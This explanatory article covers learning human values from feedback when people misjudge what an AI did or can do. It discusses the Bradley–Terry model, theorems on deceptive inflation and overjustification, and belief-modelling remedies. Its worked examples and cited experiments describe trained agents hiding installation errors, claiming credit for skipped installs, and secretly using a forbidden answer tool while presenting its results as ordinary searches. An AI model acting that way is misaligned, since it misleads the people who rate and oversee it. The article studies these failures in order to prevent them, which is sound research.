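# Inferring human values from people who hold mistaken beliefs about the AI

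## How machines learn what people want, and where beliefs about the machine enter

Value learning is the task of inferring what a person wants from what they say, choose or rate, so that an AI system can act on it. It is needed because people find it hard to write down their wishes in a form a machine can follow. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. It is unclear how to define success as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, yet almost anyone can tell a decent attempt from a bad one. So engineers collect people's reactions (comparisons, ratings, corrections, instructions, ordinary use) and infer a definition of success from them.

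People's reactions to an AI depend on what they believe about it. A user presses thumbs-up for what she thinks the system did, and refuses help based on the help she expects to get. If she is wrong, her reaction still enters the data and looks the same as everyone else's. *Goal Alignment* (2023) treats the gap between what users expect an agent to do and what it does as one of the main causes of misalignment, in which AI systems pursue something other than what their users want.

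### Rewards, policies and feedback

Most of the theory uses terms from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score. A *reward function* assigns each situation or action a number for how much the person values it. A *policy* is a rule for what the AI does in each situation. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of situations and actions. For example, a travel assistant opens a search page, compares fares, picks one and pays. The *return* of a trajectory is its total reward, often with later rewards counting slightly less. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy with a high return.

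*Inverse reinforcement learning* works backwards from behaviour to the reward function that would explain it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe this as inverting a model of choice. The model specifies how a person with given preferences would act, and inverting it means finding which preferences make the observed actions likely. The method needs behaviour to observe, but people cannot demonstrate every task. Few could, for example, steer a robot with many joints and a body nothing like their own.

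Comparisons avoid this problem. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip they preferred. One neural network fitted a reward function to the answers while another learned a policy that scored well on it. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. The contractors spent three to five seconds on a typical pair, and an experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time.

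*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the form of RLHF that made chatbots usable. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to those choices, usually a copy of the same language model altered to output a single number. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert treats RLHF as one component of current training, alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. AI systems also now do some of the judging that people used to do. A labeller's mistaken beliefs can corrupt the training of manner, style and other qualities that no program can verify, which RLHF is mainly used to train, but they cannot corrupt an automatic check of a sum.

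### The standard preference model

To get from choices to a reward function, a learner needs a *preference model*, an assumed formula that links what the person values to the choices they report. Most work uses the same one. If G(A) and G(B) are the returns of two trajectories, the chance that the person picks A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(G(A)-G(B))\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

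Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive number that measures how reliably the person picks the better option. With β = 1, the probability of choosing A is 50% when the two returns are equal, 73% when A's return is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3. Statisticians call this formula the Bradley–Terry model, after a 1952 paper. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players predicts who will win. Fitting a reward model means finding the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

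What makes the formula so useful is that one can also solve it for the returns. If a person picks A with probability p, then

$$G(A)-G(B)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With such probabilities for every pair of trajectories, a learner can recover the return function up to an added constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) takes as its baseline the earlier result that, when people see everything, enough comparisons determine the best policy. Few would defend the formula as an account of human psychology. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents it as a local approximation and does not claim that human values are literally a single number or follow a logistic curve.

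The same idea applies to many kinds of feedback besides comparisons. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats demonstrations, physical corrections, spoken instructions and even use of the off switch as roughly rational choices from a set of options, where each option stands for something the robot would do. With the off switch, the person chooses between letting the robot complete its planned trajectory and making it stop partway and stay idle. If they switch it off, the learner infers that they prefer the stop and lowers its estimate of how much they value what the robot was about to do.

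### The assumption that people know what they are judging

In the formula, G(A) is the return of what really happened. The person's choice can depend on this number only if they know what happened or, in the case of the off switch, what was going to happen. This assumption may be close enough for a two-second clip of a simulated robot, but it is very strong for an assistant that spends an hour in someone's files and then reports back in a paragraph. Lang and colleagues note that earlier theoretical analyses of RLHF assumed that evaluators observe the full state of the world. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, add that standard methods assume people judge a trajectory only by the events in it, without considering what might have gone wrong or what the AI would do afterwards.

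Lang and colleagues correct the formula by replacing only G(A), using instead the return that the person *expects*, given what they saw and what they believe. This correction is easy to write down but harder to use, because using it requires knowing what the person believes.

Having the user write the reward function by hand instead of making comparisons doesn't help either. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe an agent that can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor wants the safe state but is wrong about which switch leads to it, so she writes a reward function that sends the agent to the unsafe one. In this example, no reward function would both look right to her and produce the result she wants. It makes little sense here to ask for her "true" reward function, because she has only a wish for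 a certain outcome and a mistaken belief about how the agent gets there.

### Four ways to be wrong about an AI

People can be wrong about what the AI *did*. Lang and colleagues give the case of an assistant that tries to install some software, hits an error and redirects the error message to where the user won't see it. The user sees no error, assumes that the installation worked and prefers this run to one that shows an error. Her choice accurately reflects her values, but it is based on a successful installation that never happened.

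They can also misjudge what it *can do, or will do next*. Dandekar and colleagues imagine a car with two routes, a short one along a cliff edge and a long one well away from it. A labeller who believes that the car will drive perfectly after training prefers the cliff road. If the car turns out to drive slightly clumsily, that preference will have taught it to take a road where a small slip is fatal. A labeller who underrates a good car will send it the long way round unnecessarily, which is a less serious mistake but easy to overlook.

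People also have beliefs about what the AI *intends*. Suppose a shopping assistant recommends the more expensive of two laptops because it fits what the customer asked for. The customer suspects that the assistant is working for the shop and buys the cheaper one. A learner that doesn't account for this suspicion will infer that the customer prefers low prices.

The last kind of mistaken belief concerns *how the AI learns from the person*. Suppose a user who likes short answers gives a thumbs-down to a long, accurate one because she believes this will make her own chatbot terser from the next day. Lambert explains that some companies use such ratings to train later models, while others use them only to compare models. Either way, her rating counts against an accurate answer. Not knowing how the machine learns does not necessarily do harm. Christiano and colleagues report that their method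 worked even though the raters, who were only asked which clip was better, did not understand the algorithm. Problems arise when people adjust their answers to fit a theory of how the machine learns. Surveys and interviews are needed to find out how many users hold such theories, or any of these mistaken beliefs.

### False beliefs about the world, and plain slips

Much of the older literature deals with false beliefs about things other than the AI. In one example from Evans and colleagues, a diner may be heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, describe a doctor who prescribes penicillin to a patient with a severe allergy to it. An intern who assumed the doctor's beliefs were correct would have to conclude that she wants to harm the patient or that the allergy has gone. The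 sensible guess is that she does not know about the allergy. Critch and Krueger argue more generally that a learner that does not allow for false beliefs will interpret a failure as intentional. *BASIS* (2026) tests language models on a modern equivalent, in which a user sees only an error about a missing software module but needs to switch to the correct software environment.

Mathematically, these cases look much like the four kinds above, and the border is not sharp (the mixed-up switches could go on either side). They differ in practice because, when the false belief is about the AI, the system that learns from the mistake is also the thing the person is mistaken about. Its logs may record what it really did, and training on the mistake changes its behaviour, which gives people new things to be right or wrong about.

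People also make random errors, such as misclicking or losing concentration after many comparisons. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. β plays a similar role in the formula, where a lower value means more noise. Evans and colleagues warn against treating false beliefs the same way, because false beliefs push choices in a consistent direction. Some later methods adjust β to the situation, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues for adjusting it to the particular responses being compared. But as long as β is positive, the learner still infers that an option people choose more often than not is the better one, even if they chose it because of a mistake.

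### One declined flight

An invented example shows how much hangs on this. An assistant that is in fact good at booking travel offers to book a user's flight, and she declines. Suppose that wanting to delegate and believing the assistant competent are independent, each with a prior probability of 0.5. She declines with probability 0.1 if both hold and 0.9 otherwise. That leaves four possibilities:

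| Wants to delegate | Thinks it competent | Prior | Chance of declining | Prior × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| yes | no | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| no | yes | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 |
| no | no | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 |

A learner that assumes her belief is correct keeps only the rows in which she thinks the assistant is competent, and puts the probability that she dislikes delegating at 0.225 / 0.250 = 0.90. A learner that allows for a false belief keeps all four rows and gets 0.450 / 0.700, or about 0.64. A learner that is told she thinks the assistant is incompetent keeps only the two rows with "no" in the second column. These carry equal weight, so the probability is 0.50, the same as before she refused. Her refusal is then no evidence about whether she likes to delegate, because she would probably have refused either way.

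The independence assumption may not hold, because people who distrust an assistant may well also enjoy doing things themselves. A refusal would then carry some information even in the last case. But her behaviour is the same in every case, so the difference between 0.90 and 0.50 comes entirely from what the learner assumes about her beliefs.

More data of the same sort does not close that gap. Suppose she wants to delegate but thinks the assistant is hopeless, so she turns down nine offers in ten. If the learner assumes she is well informed, each refusal multiplies the odds that she dislikes delegating by nine. The probability rises from 0.90 after one refusal to 0.988 after two and 0.999 after three. Each acceptance divides the odds by nine, but refusals are nine times as common, so the learner becomes increasingly confident that she dislikes delegating, which is false. The more cautious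 learner's estimate rises only from 0.64 to two thirds, because three rows of the table predict her refusals equally well and she dislikes delegating in two of them. To get further, it would need a different sort of evidence, such as her answer to a question about what she thinks the assistant can do. Whether beliefs and values can be told apart in general is a harder problem. By contrast, about ten offers would be enough to learn the preference of a user who wants to delegate, trusts the assistant and declines one offer in ten by accident.

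Lang and colleagues prove a similar result for RLHF. If what happened fully determines what people observe, the standard method favours whichever policy *looks* best to them given their beliefs, even with unlimited comparisons.

How badly a learner misjudges what a person wants depends on how wrong its model of that person is. In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that a learner's inferences were far worse when it wrongly assumed the person was noisy but rational than when it correctly modelled the person's irrationality. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys the product in the flashy package because she could not properly evaluate the cheaper one. A robot that doesn't know this infers that she values flashy packaging. In the paper's most extreme case, the learner's estimate moves strongly towards the opposite of what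 the person wants.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that where actions vary continuously, a tiny error in the model of the person can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. The proof relies on a contrived person who behaves oddly at exactly the actions in the dataset. Under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the average mismatch between the assumed and the real behaviour. Many natural biases met this condition in their experiments, so a slightly wrong model should usually cause only a small error in the reward. In the flight example, though, the model is badly wrong. The trusting learner predicts that a user who wants to delegate will refuse one time in ten, but she refuses nine times in ten.

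## Theory: when the person misjudges what the AI did

In 2017, people trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by watching videos of its attempts and judging them. Some thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of the ball, so they gave positive feedback to the wrong behaviour. Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray described the case in a post for OpenAI, and *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) retells it.

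These people knew they wanted the hand to grasp the ball. A learner that knew what they believed the hand was doing could have attributed their approval to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the ball. Lang and Forré build a theory on this idea. Whether it works depends on how much the learner has to know about people's beliefs, and on whether their feedback then contains enough information to infer their values.

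### Training for what looks good

Lang and colleagues had already worked out the mathematics in 2024, starting from their corrected preference formula, in which a labeller compares the returns she expects. She sees only an observation O(s) of the trajectory s, such as a video from one angle or the log of a session. From this she forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which gives a probability to each trajectory s′ that might lie behind what she saw. The return she expects is then

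$$G_{\text{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid O(s))\,G(s').$$

Given enough comparisons, a standard learner recovers this apparent return, up to a constant, and uses it as if it were G. Reinforcement learning then optimises the policy π for average apparent return, J_obs(π), rather than average true return, J(π). The same happens with direct preference optimisation, a common variant of RLHF that trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

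This can go wrong even when the labeller reasons well. Lang and colleagues note that if she knew exactly which policy had produced the runs, and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J even if she saw nothing. But training changes the policy, so a belief that was right about an earlier model may be wrong about the one her ratings help to produce. Someone who has watched a hundred installations with no hidden errors has good reason to read a clean log as a success, so training rewards hiding errors.

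Lang and colleagues measure two kinds of misjudgement. The overestimation error of a run is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the same thing in the other direction:

$$E^+(s)=\max(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}(s)-G(s)),\qquad E^-(s)=\max(0,\;G(s)-G_{\text{obs}}(s)).$$

Averaging the overestimation and underestimation errors over a policy's runs gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to some reference policy, if labellers overestimate it more and it also looks better to them. It shows *overjustification* if labellers underestimate it less but its true return is lower, which means it has given up too much return to make a good impression. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting going through last week's work, when fifteen minutes would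 have been enough and would have left the rest for next steps. The student is worse off as a result, even though the supervisor is better informed.

Neither definition depends on what the agent intends. "Deceptive" here means only that training systematically produces false beliefs in the person because those beliefs raise the score. A policy can even count as deceptive for concealing bad outcomes that it did nothing to cause, if concealing them raises its score.

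The main theorem is that when standard RLHF goes wrong in this setting, it produces at least one of the two faults. It has conditions. What happened must fully determine what the labeller sees, though several different events may look the same to her. The policy that looks best must not be truly best, and the truly best policy must not be among those that look best. The best-looking policy then shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one. The reason fits in one line:

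$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi).$$

The best-looking policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so J_obs − J is larger. Since this difference equals Ē⁺ − Ē⁻, Ē⁺ must be higher or Ē⁻ must be lower. If Ē⁺ is higher, the policy is deceptively inflated, because it also looks better. If Ē⁻ is lower, the policy overjustifies, because it is also worse.

The same equation implies that if labellers never misjudge a run by more than δ, the policy that RLHF selects is at most 2δ worse than the best one. So the theorem doesn't justify distrusting all positive feedback. It matters most when labellers can misjudge a run by a lot, as they can when an agent works for an hour and leaves a short log.

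### A hidden installation failure

The assistant that hides an installation error has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards. The drivers are worth 1 to the labeller and a working CUDA is worth 10. A failed attempt at CUDA is worth −5, or −6 if the assistant suppresses the error message, because she dislikes hidden failures.

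She reads only the log. Suppose it shows that the agent installed the drivers and contains nothing about CUDA. Either the agent stopped there, for a return of 1, or it tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error, for a return of 1 − 6 = −5. If she gives each a probability of 50%, she expects a return of −2. If the log openly reports the failure, she knows that the return was 1 − 5 = −4. She therefore prefers the log with nothing about CUDA, even though a hidden failure is worse than an open one.

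The table applies the paper's formulas to two of its settings. In case A, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and when the log is silent, the labeller believes there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. In case B, CUDA installs successfully one time in ten, and she believes that chance is 90%.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | A: true value | A: apparent value | B: true value | B: apparent value |
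|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| installs CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| installs CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In case A, normal logging is truly best, but hiding errors looks best to the labeller, so standard RLHF selects hiding. Half of the runs fail, and when errors are hidden she overestimates the return of each failed run by 3. This is deceptive inflation, with Ē⁺ equal to 1.5, compared with zero for normal logging. Normal logging would look better to her only if she were more than 83% sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure. This threshold is 5/(5 + r), where r is the extra penalty she places on concealment (here 1), so a larger penalty lowers the threshold.

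In case B she is suspicious enough that the agent no longer hides anything. But CUDA now fails nine times out of ten, so the agent should stop after the drivers. If it does, it leaves the log that she reads as a probable cover-up. The agent therefore learns overjustification, which here means running an installation in full view that will probably fail, because this looks better to her than seeming to hide something.

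Telling labellers to be more suspicious would work in case A, but in case B no level of suspicion leads standard RLHF to the right policy. Stopping always produces the suspicious log, while a hidden attempt produces it only when the installation fails. So as long as CUDA has any chance of installing, a hidden attempt looks better than stopping.

Lang and colleagues pair this with an example about installing NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, where the installation logs a message only if it fails. The agent can switch on detailed logging, which the labeller would rather not read. If installation succeeds half the time, the best choice is to install without detailed logging. This never looks best to the labeller, though, because it produces either the same silent log as doing nothing or a visible error. The agent therefore doesn't learn to do it, whatever she believes about silent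 logs. If she thinks there is more than a 30% chance that a silent log means success, the agent learns to skip the installation and take credit for it. Below 30%, it learns to install with detailed logging.

### Telling the learner what the labeller believes

Lang and colleagues also tested a learner that knows the labeller's beliefs exactly and uses them to fit the reward function. They used simulated labellers in four settings, two with CUDA and two with NumPy. The standard method chose a suboptimal policy in all four, while the learner that knew the beliefs found the best policy in three.

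It failed in case A above, where it still learned to hide errors. When CUDA installs without trouble, the log looks the same whether or not the agent was suppressing errors. The labeller's choices therefore reveal only the average value she puts on the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she thinks they are equally likely, a reward function that adds 10 to success with suppressed errors and subtracts 10 from success with normal logging predicts all her choices correctly. It also makes suppressing errors the best policy by a wide margin.

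Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the *ambiguity*, the set of differences between return functions that would produce the same feedback. Case B has it too, and they attribute the learner's success there to luck. The NumPy settings have none. So the learner succeeded both times that the theory guaranteed success, and one of the two times that it didn't. When Lang and colleagues varied the labeller's suspicion and the size of the penalties, the standard method switched behaviour where the formulas predicted, except in four settings in the NumPy example.

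These experiments check the mathematics but provide little evidence about people. The simulated labellers followed the assumed formula exactly, the reward model was trained on their exact choice probabilities, and there were only 28 pairs of trajectories to compare. The experiments also used a table of the labellers' beliefs, which would not be available for real people.

### From trajectories to features

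No real labeller has such a table in her head either. In a complex environment nobody assigns probabilities to complete sequences of events, as Lang and colleagues themselves concede. Lang and Forré replace these sequences with *features*, the higher-level properties that people notice and care about. A trajectory ξ contains each feature to some degree, and a list of numbers λ(ξ) records how much of each is really there. An observation o gives the labeller an impression of how much is there, ε(o). Her values are a list of weights w, one per feature. Then

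$$\text{true return}=\lambda(\xi)\cdot w,\qquad \text{feedback}=\varepsilon(o)\cdot w,$$

where the dot means multiplying each feature's strength by its weight and adding up. The weights are the same in both formulas, and this is what lets a learner get from one to the other. It finds weights that explain the feedback given what the labeller believed, then applies them to what really happened. For simplicity, Lang and Forré assume that she can report her feedback as a number, and they deal with comparisons in an appendix.

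This version also covers a labeller who sees everything and fails to understand it. Their main example is a person judging code written by an AI. Four features matter to her: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Lang and Forré leave her weights open, so suppose they are −10, −2, 1 and 3. She reads five blocks of code:

| Block | What she perceives | What she misses | Her rating |
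|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | syntax error 1, validity 1 | nothing | 1 |
| 2 | simplicity 1, validity 1 | nothing | 4 |
| 3 | syntax error 3, validity 2 | nothing | 0 |
| 4 | validity 1 | vulnerability 1 | 3 |
| 5 | vulnerability 1, validity 1 | nothing | −7 |

Suppose a learner is given only the first four blocks, with her ratings and what she perceived in each. It can infer from block 4 that validity has a weight of 3, and then from blocks 1 and 2 that syntax errors have a weight of −2 and simplicity a weight of 1. Block 3 confirms these weights. But she perceived no vulnerability in any of the four blocks, so any weight for vulnerabilities, whether −10 or +10, fits her ratings perfectly. A learner that happened to settle on +10 would reward code for having security vulnerabilities.

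In general, the ambiguity comes from changes to the weights that make no difference to any rating. Lang and Forré prove that it consists of exactly the returns which such changes produce when one applies them to the true features:

$$\text{ambiguity}=\{\,\lambda(\cdot)\cdot v \;:\; \varepsilon(o)\cdot v=0 \text{ for every observation } o\,\}.$$

Here v can be any change that affects only the weight on vulnerabilities. If the learner already knows that some weights are impossible, v is limited to changes consistent with that knowledge, which can reduce the ambiguity.

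A standard learner makes a different mistake. Suppose it can detect the vulnerability in block 4 and assumes that she saw it too. She gave the block a score of 3, which is what validity alone is worth, so the learner concludes that vulnerabilities don't matter to her.

In block 5, she does see the flaw, and she rates the block −7. If her ratings contain no noise, this one block is enough for a learner that knows what she noticed to resolve the ambiguity and set the weight at −10. That learner can also work out that block 4's true value to her is −7, not the 3 she gave it. The standard learner has two blocks with identical features and very different ratings. Its best fit averages the two ratings, which gives a weight of −5. If she had noticed only one vulnerability in ten, the weight would have been −1. So a standard learner gives a flaw less weight the harder it is to spot.

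### Which flaws a labeller has to be able to see

Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* if it leaves no ambiguity. This holds if the true features of every possible trajectory can be written as a weighted sum of impressions that the labeller has somewhere in the data. In practice, she must at least sometimes think she sees each flaw that can occur. This is the most encouraging part of the theory, because it demands much less than spotting every instance. A company could meet this requirement by having experts thoroughly examine a small sample of runs. Lang and colleagues mention a similar approach, which mixes a few expensive evaluations based on full information with many cheap ones.

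The requirement still excludes some cases. For example, if no labeller recognises a certain type of vulnerability in any block of code, modelling the labellers' beliefs cannot reveal how much they would mind it.

Prior knowledge can sometimes fill such a gap. In an example from Lang and Forré, stories for a child called Alice have four features: rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her ratings of four suitable stories are enough to work out how much weight she gives each feature. Three are enough if the learner can assume that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree. The learner then relies on that assumption about children instead of a fourth rating from Alice.

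### How accurate the belief model has to be

The code example depended on the learner knowing that the labeller missed the vulnerability in block 4 and saw the one in block 5. Suppose a second labeller sees the vulnerability in block 4 but does not care about security. She also gives the block a 3. The learner can't tell from the rating alone whether a labeller missed the vulnerability or didn't mind it, so it needs the belief model to distinguish the two cases. Lang and Forré acknowledge that some belief models are useless for this purpose, including a trivial one whose only feature is "goodness". Their theory assumes a good belief model and derives what follows from it.

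The belief model does not have to be perfect. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return function. The error in the return function can be larger when the situation is closer to being ambiguous. Suppose the labeller perceives the vulnerability in block 5 at its full strength of 1, and the learner assumes 0.9. To explain her rating, the learner needs a weight of about −11, which is close to the true −10. If she had only a faint suspicion, with a strength of 0.1, and the learner assumed 0.2, the inferred weight would be −5. The belief model is off by 0.1 in both cases, but the error in the weight is much larger when she barely notices the flaw, which is the kind of case where one would want a belief model.

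As with the declined flights, more feedback of the same kind does not remove this error. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyses a related problem, in which the *learner* cannot see the full situation and reconstructs it with an imperfect model. Its bound on the error in the learned reward has one term for having too few comparisons and another for the imperfect model, and only the first shrinks as people supply more comparisons. The paper does not cover mistaken labellers, but their case has the same division between error that more comparisons reduce and error that they do not.

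Lang and Forré also offer an approach that doesn't require the exact belief model. One belief model *covers* another if it can reproduce every combination of feedback and true returns that the other allows. If the learner's model is complete and covers the labeller's real one, then any weights that fit her feedback give the correct return function, even if the learner doesn't know which features she really uses.

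The drawback of a covering model is that it is at least as ambiguous as the model it covers, and richer models are usually more ambiguous. A learner that allows for everything a person might be thinking is likely to include the truth, but it may be unable to identify it.

Lang and Forré illustrate this with a small version of the robot hand example. A hand moves around a two-by-two grid that contains a button, and the evaluator wants it to press when it is over the button. She watches from below, so she can tell left from right but not how far up anything is. If the learner tracks exact positions and may reward any of them, her feedback leaves the return function ambiguous. For example, giving +1 for pressing in one wrong position and −1 for pressing in its mirror image would not change her feedback. If the learner assumes that she does not care about the orientation of the scene and that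 only presses can earn a reward, the ambiguity disappears, and it recovers the right return function even though she never gets a full view of the grid.

### A foundation model in place of the labeller

For chatbots and coding agents, nobody can list the features, so Lang and Forré propose taking them from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data that developers adapt to many tasks. They would feed the network a complete trajectory and use its internal activations as the true features λ. They would feed a version of the same network what the labeller saw and use those activations as her impressions ε. The learner fits weights that predict her feedback from ε. It then applies these weights to λ to score what really happened, and trains the policy on the scores.

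The hope is that this model covers the labeller's real one. It will if a single linear formula can translate the network's activations into her features, both for what really happened and for what she believes. Nobody has to find this formula, as long as it exists. There is some evidence for the part about what really happened, since researchers have found many human concepts encoded linearly inside large networks, and tools called sparse autoencoders already turn activations into features that people can interpret.

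The second half is harder, and Lang and Forré call it the most speculative part of the proposal. The network standing in for the labeller must fail to detect whatever she doesn't notice. That may be easy for the robot hand, because one can give the network the same video from the same angle. The method is then close to ordinary RLHF, except that during reward training the reward model receives only what the labeller saw. This looks like the most practical idea in the paper, since it needs no theory of her psychology.

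The code example is much harder to handle, because the labeller sees every line. A capable network will detect the vulnerability that she overlooks, and the learner will then infer, like the standard learner above, that she does not mind it. Lang and Forré suggest prompting the network to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tuning it to do so, or using a less capable version from earlier in its training. They admit that a network may imitate a person in its answers without doing so internally. Researchers can sometimes read from a network's activations that a statement is true even while the network outputs the opposite. As evidence that the imitation can also be internal, they cite a model trained to predict human behaviour in psychology experiments, whose activations also helped predict people's brain activity. An earlier version of a network would be weaker, but there is no particular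 reason to expect it to miss the same things as a tired human reviewer.

Comparisons also reveal the feedback only up to an added constant, and with ordinary network activations this constant may cause problems when the learner moves from impressions to real events. Lang and Forré leave it to experiments to show how much this matters, but they ran none on the proposal, which they present as preliminary. They suggest starting with simulated labellers whose features are known, in environments small enough to calculate the ambiguity exactly, and checking separately whether the stand-in network has the blind spots it should have.

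### Experiments with agents

More recent work gives stronger evidence for the problem than for the proposed solution. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models to answer questions with a search tool. The models also had a forbidden tool that gave access to the correct answers, and the reward depended only on what an evaluator would see at the end. Before this training, the models used the forbidden tool on fewer than 1% of questions. Afterwards they used it on at least 99.7%, and the share they answered correctly without it fell to zero, from 16% to 33% before training. In 5% to 15% of cases, they also presented the forbidden tool's result as the result of an ordinary search.

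The theory predicts this result when the evaluator cannot see an action that raises the apparent return. But such training does not always have this effect. In a role-playing task from the same paper, where an agent could admit or conceal its own mistakes and hidden motives, training on the reward raised the rate of deception in one model and lowered it in the other two. The evaluator in these experiments was a scoring rule with no beliefs, so the experiments do not test whether modelling a person's beliefs would have helped. Other researchers have trained language models on the judgements of real people who were misled.

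Li and colleagues doubt that it would. They argue that hand-specified belief models do not carry over to open-ended tasks, and they instead train a second model to search the full record for deception. Their criticism seems right about the belief tables in the 2024 paper, which Lang and colleagues could fill in only because the example had eight possible trajectories. But the foundation-model proposal is meant to avoid specifying beliefs by hand, so the objection does not settle whether it would work. If a monitor can read the full record and reliably report what happened, though, labellers can read that report, and there is less need to work out what they would otherwise have believed.

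Neither approach helps when a person knows exactly what the AI did but is wrong about the consequences. *RLHS* (2025) makes this point about the work of Lang and colleagues, which counts only what the user gains during the interaction. For example, a customer might understand everything a shopping assistant did, approve of it, and regret the purchase a week later.

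## Theory: when the person misjudges what the AI can do next

A labeller who sees everything an AI did can still misjudge it, because most recordings stop before the consequences happen. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compares two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is speeding towards the wall but has not yet hit it. In the second, it avoids a crash and only scrapes the wall. The first clip scores higher if one counts only what happens on screen, because it contains no damage. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would choose the second, because they can see that the car in the first is about to crash.

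What happens next depends on the driver. A viewer who trusts the car to brake in time might well prefer the first clip. Her choice reflects both how much she minds damage and what she expects the car to do, so a learner must assume something about her expectations to infer how much she minds damage.

### Four ways to score a clip

Researchers have proposed four preference models for such clips. Each gives a clip a score and uses the difference between two scores in the standard logistic formula. Three of them need the idea of a *value*, V(s), which is the return someone expects from situation s onwards. Q(s, a) is the return they expect after taking action a in that situation. The *advantage* A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better or worse that action is than what they expected on average. An asterisk means that the AI acts perfectly from then on. For a clip that runs from situation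 s₀ to situation s_T, the scores are as follows, leaving out discounting:

| Model | Score of a clip | What it assumes about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)$ | She counts only what happens in the clip. |
| Regret | $\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$ | She knows how good each action is if the AI acts perfectly afterwards. |
| Belief-based advantage | $\sum_t A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)$ | She judges each action by the policy π_b that she believes the AI will follow. |
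| Bootstrapped return | $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$ | She counts what happens in the clip and adds her own guess, right or wrong, about what follows. |

Christiano and colleagues used the first formula. Knox and colleagues proposed the second, which scores a clip by its regret (the amount by which it falls short of perfect play) with the sign reversed. In the third, Dandekar and colleagues replaced perfect play with whatever the labeller imagines. The fourth comes from *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024).

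The second and fourth are more similar than they look. If actions have predictable results, the regret score equals the partial return plus V\*(s_T) − V\*(s₀). This is the bootstrapped return with correct values, minus the return the AI could have expected at the start.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) points out that most RLHF for language models treats an answer as a single decision, so the differences between preference models largely vanish. These differences matter for agents that work in many steps, when a labeller judges only some of those steps.

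### Whether people look ahead

Knox and colleagues tested the first two models on 1,812 choices by 50 people. The participants learned the rules of a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid, with all costs and rewards given in dollars. They played the game and then compared three-move clips of it. Predicting every choice with a coin flip gives a cross-entropy of 0.69, where lower is better. The partial return model scored 0.62 and the regret model scored 0.57. People took into account how promising the van's position was at the start and end of a clip.

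The researchers started with 143 people and removed those who had misunderstood the game or had preferred running into a sheep, which left these 50. The result therefore describes people who understood the task fairly well, and it is weaker evidence about how mistaken people judge.

Christiano and colleagues tried to stop people from looking ahead by telling their contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." In the racing game Enduro, contractors still tended to reward any progress towards overtaking other cars. Marklund and Van Roy cite another finding from the same paper, that the learned reward functions assigned reward to behaviour that usually comes before a reward. This is poor evidence that people look ahead, because it comes from runs in which a program calculated the 1,400 labels from the true reward.

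### Mistaking means for ends

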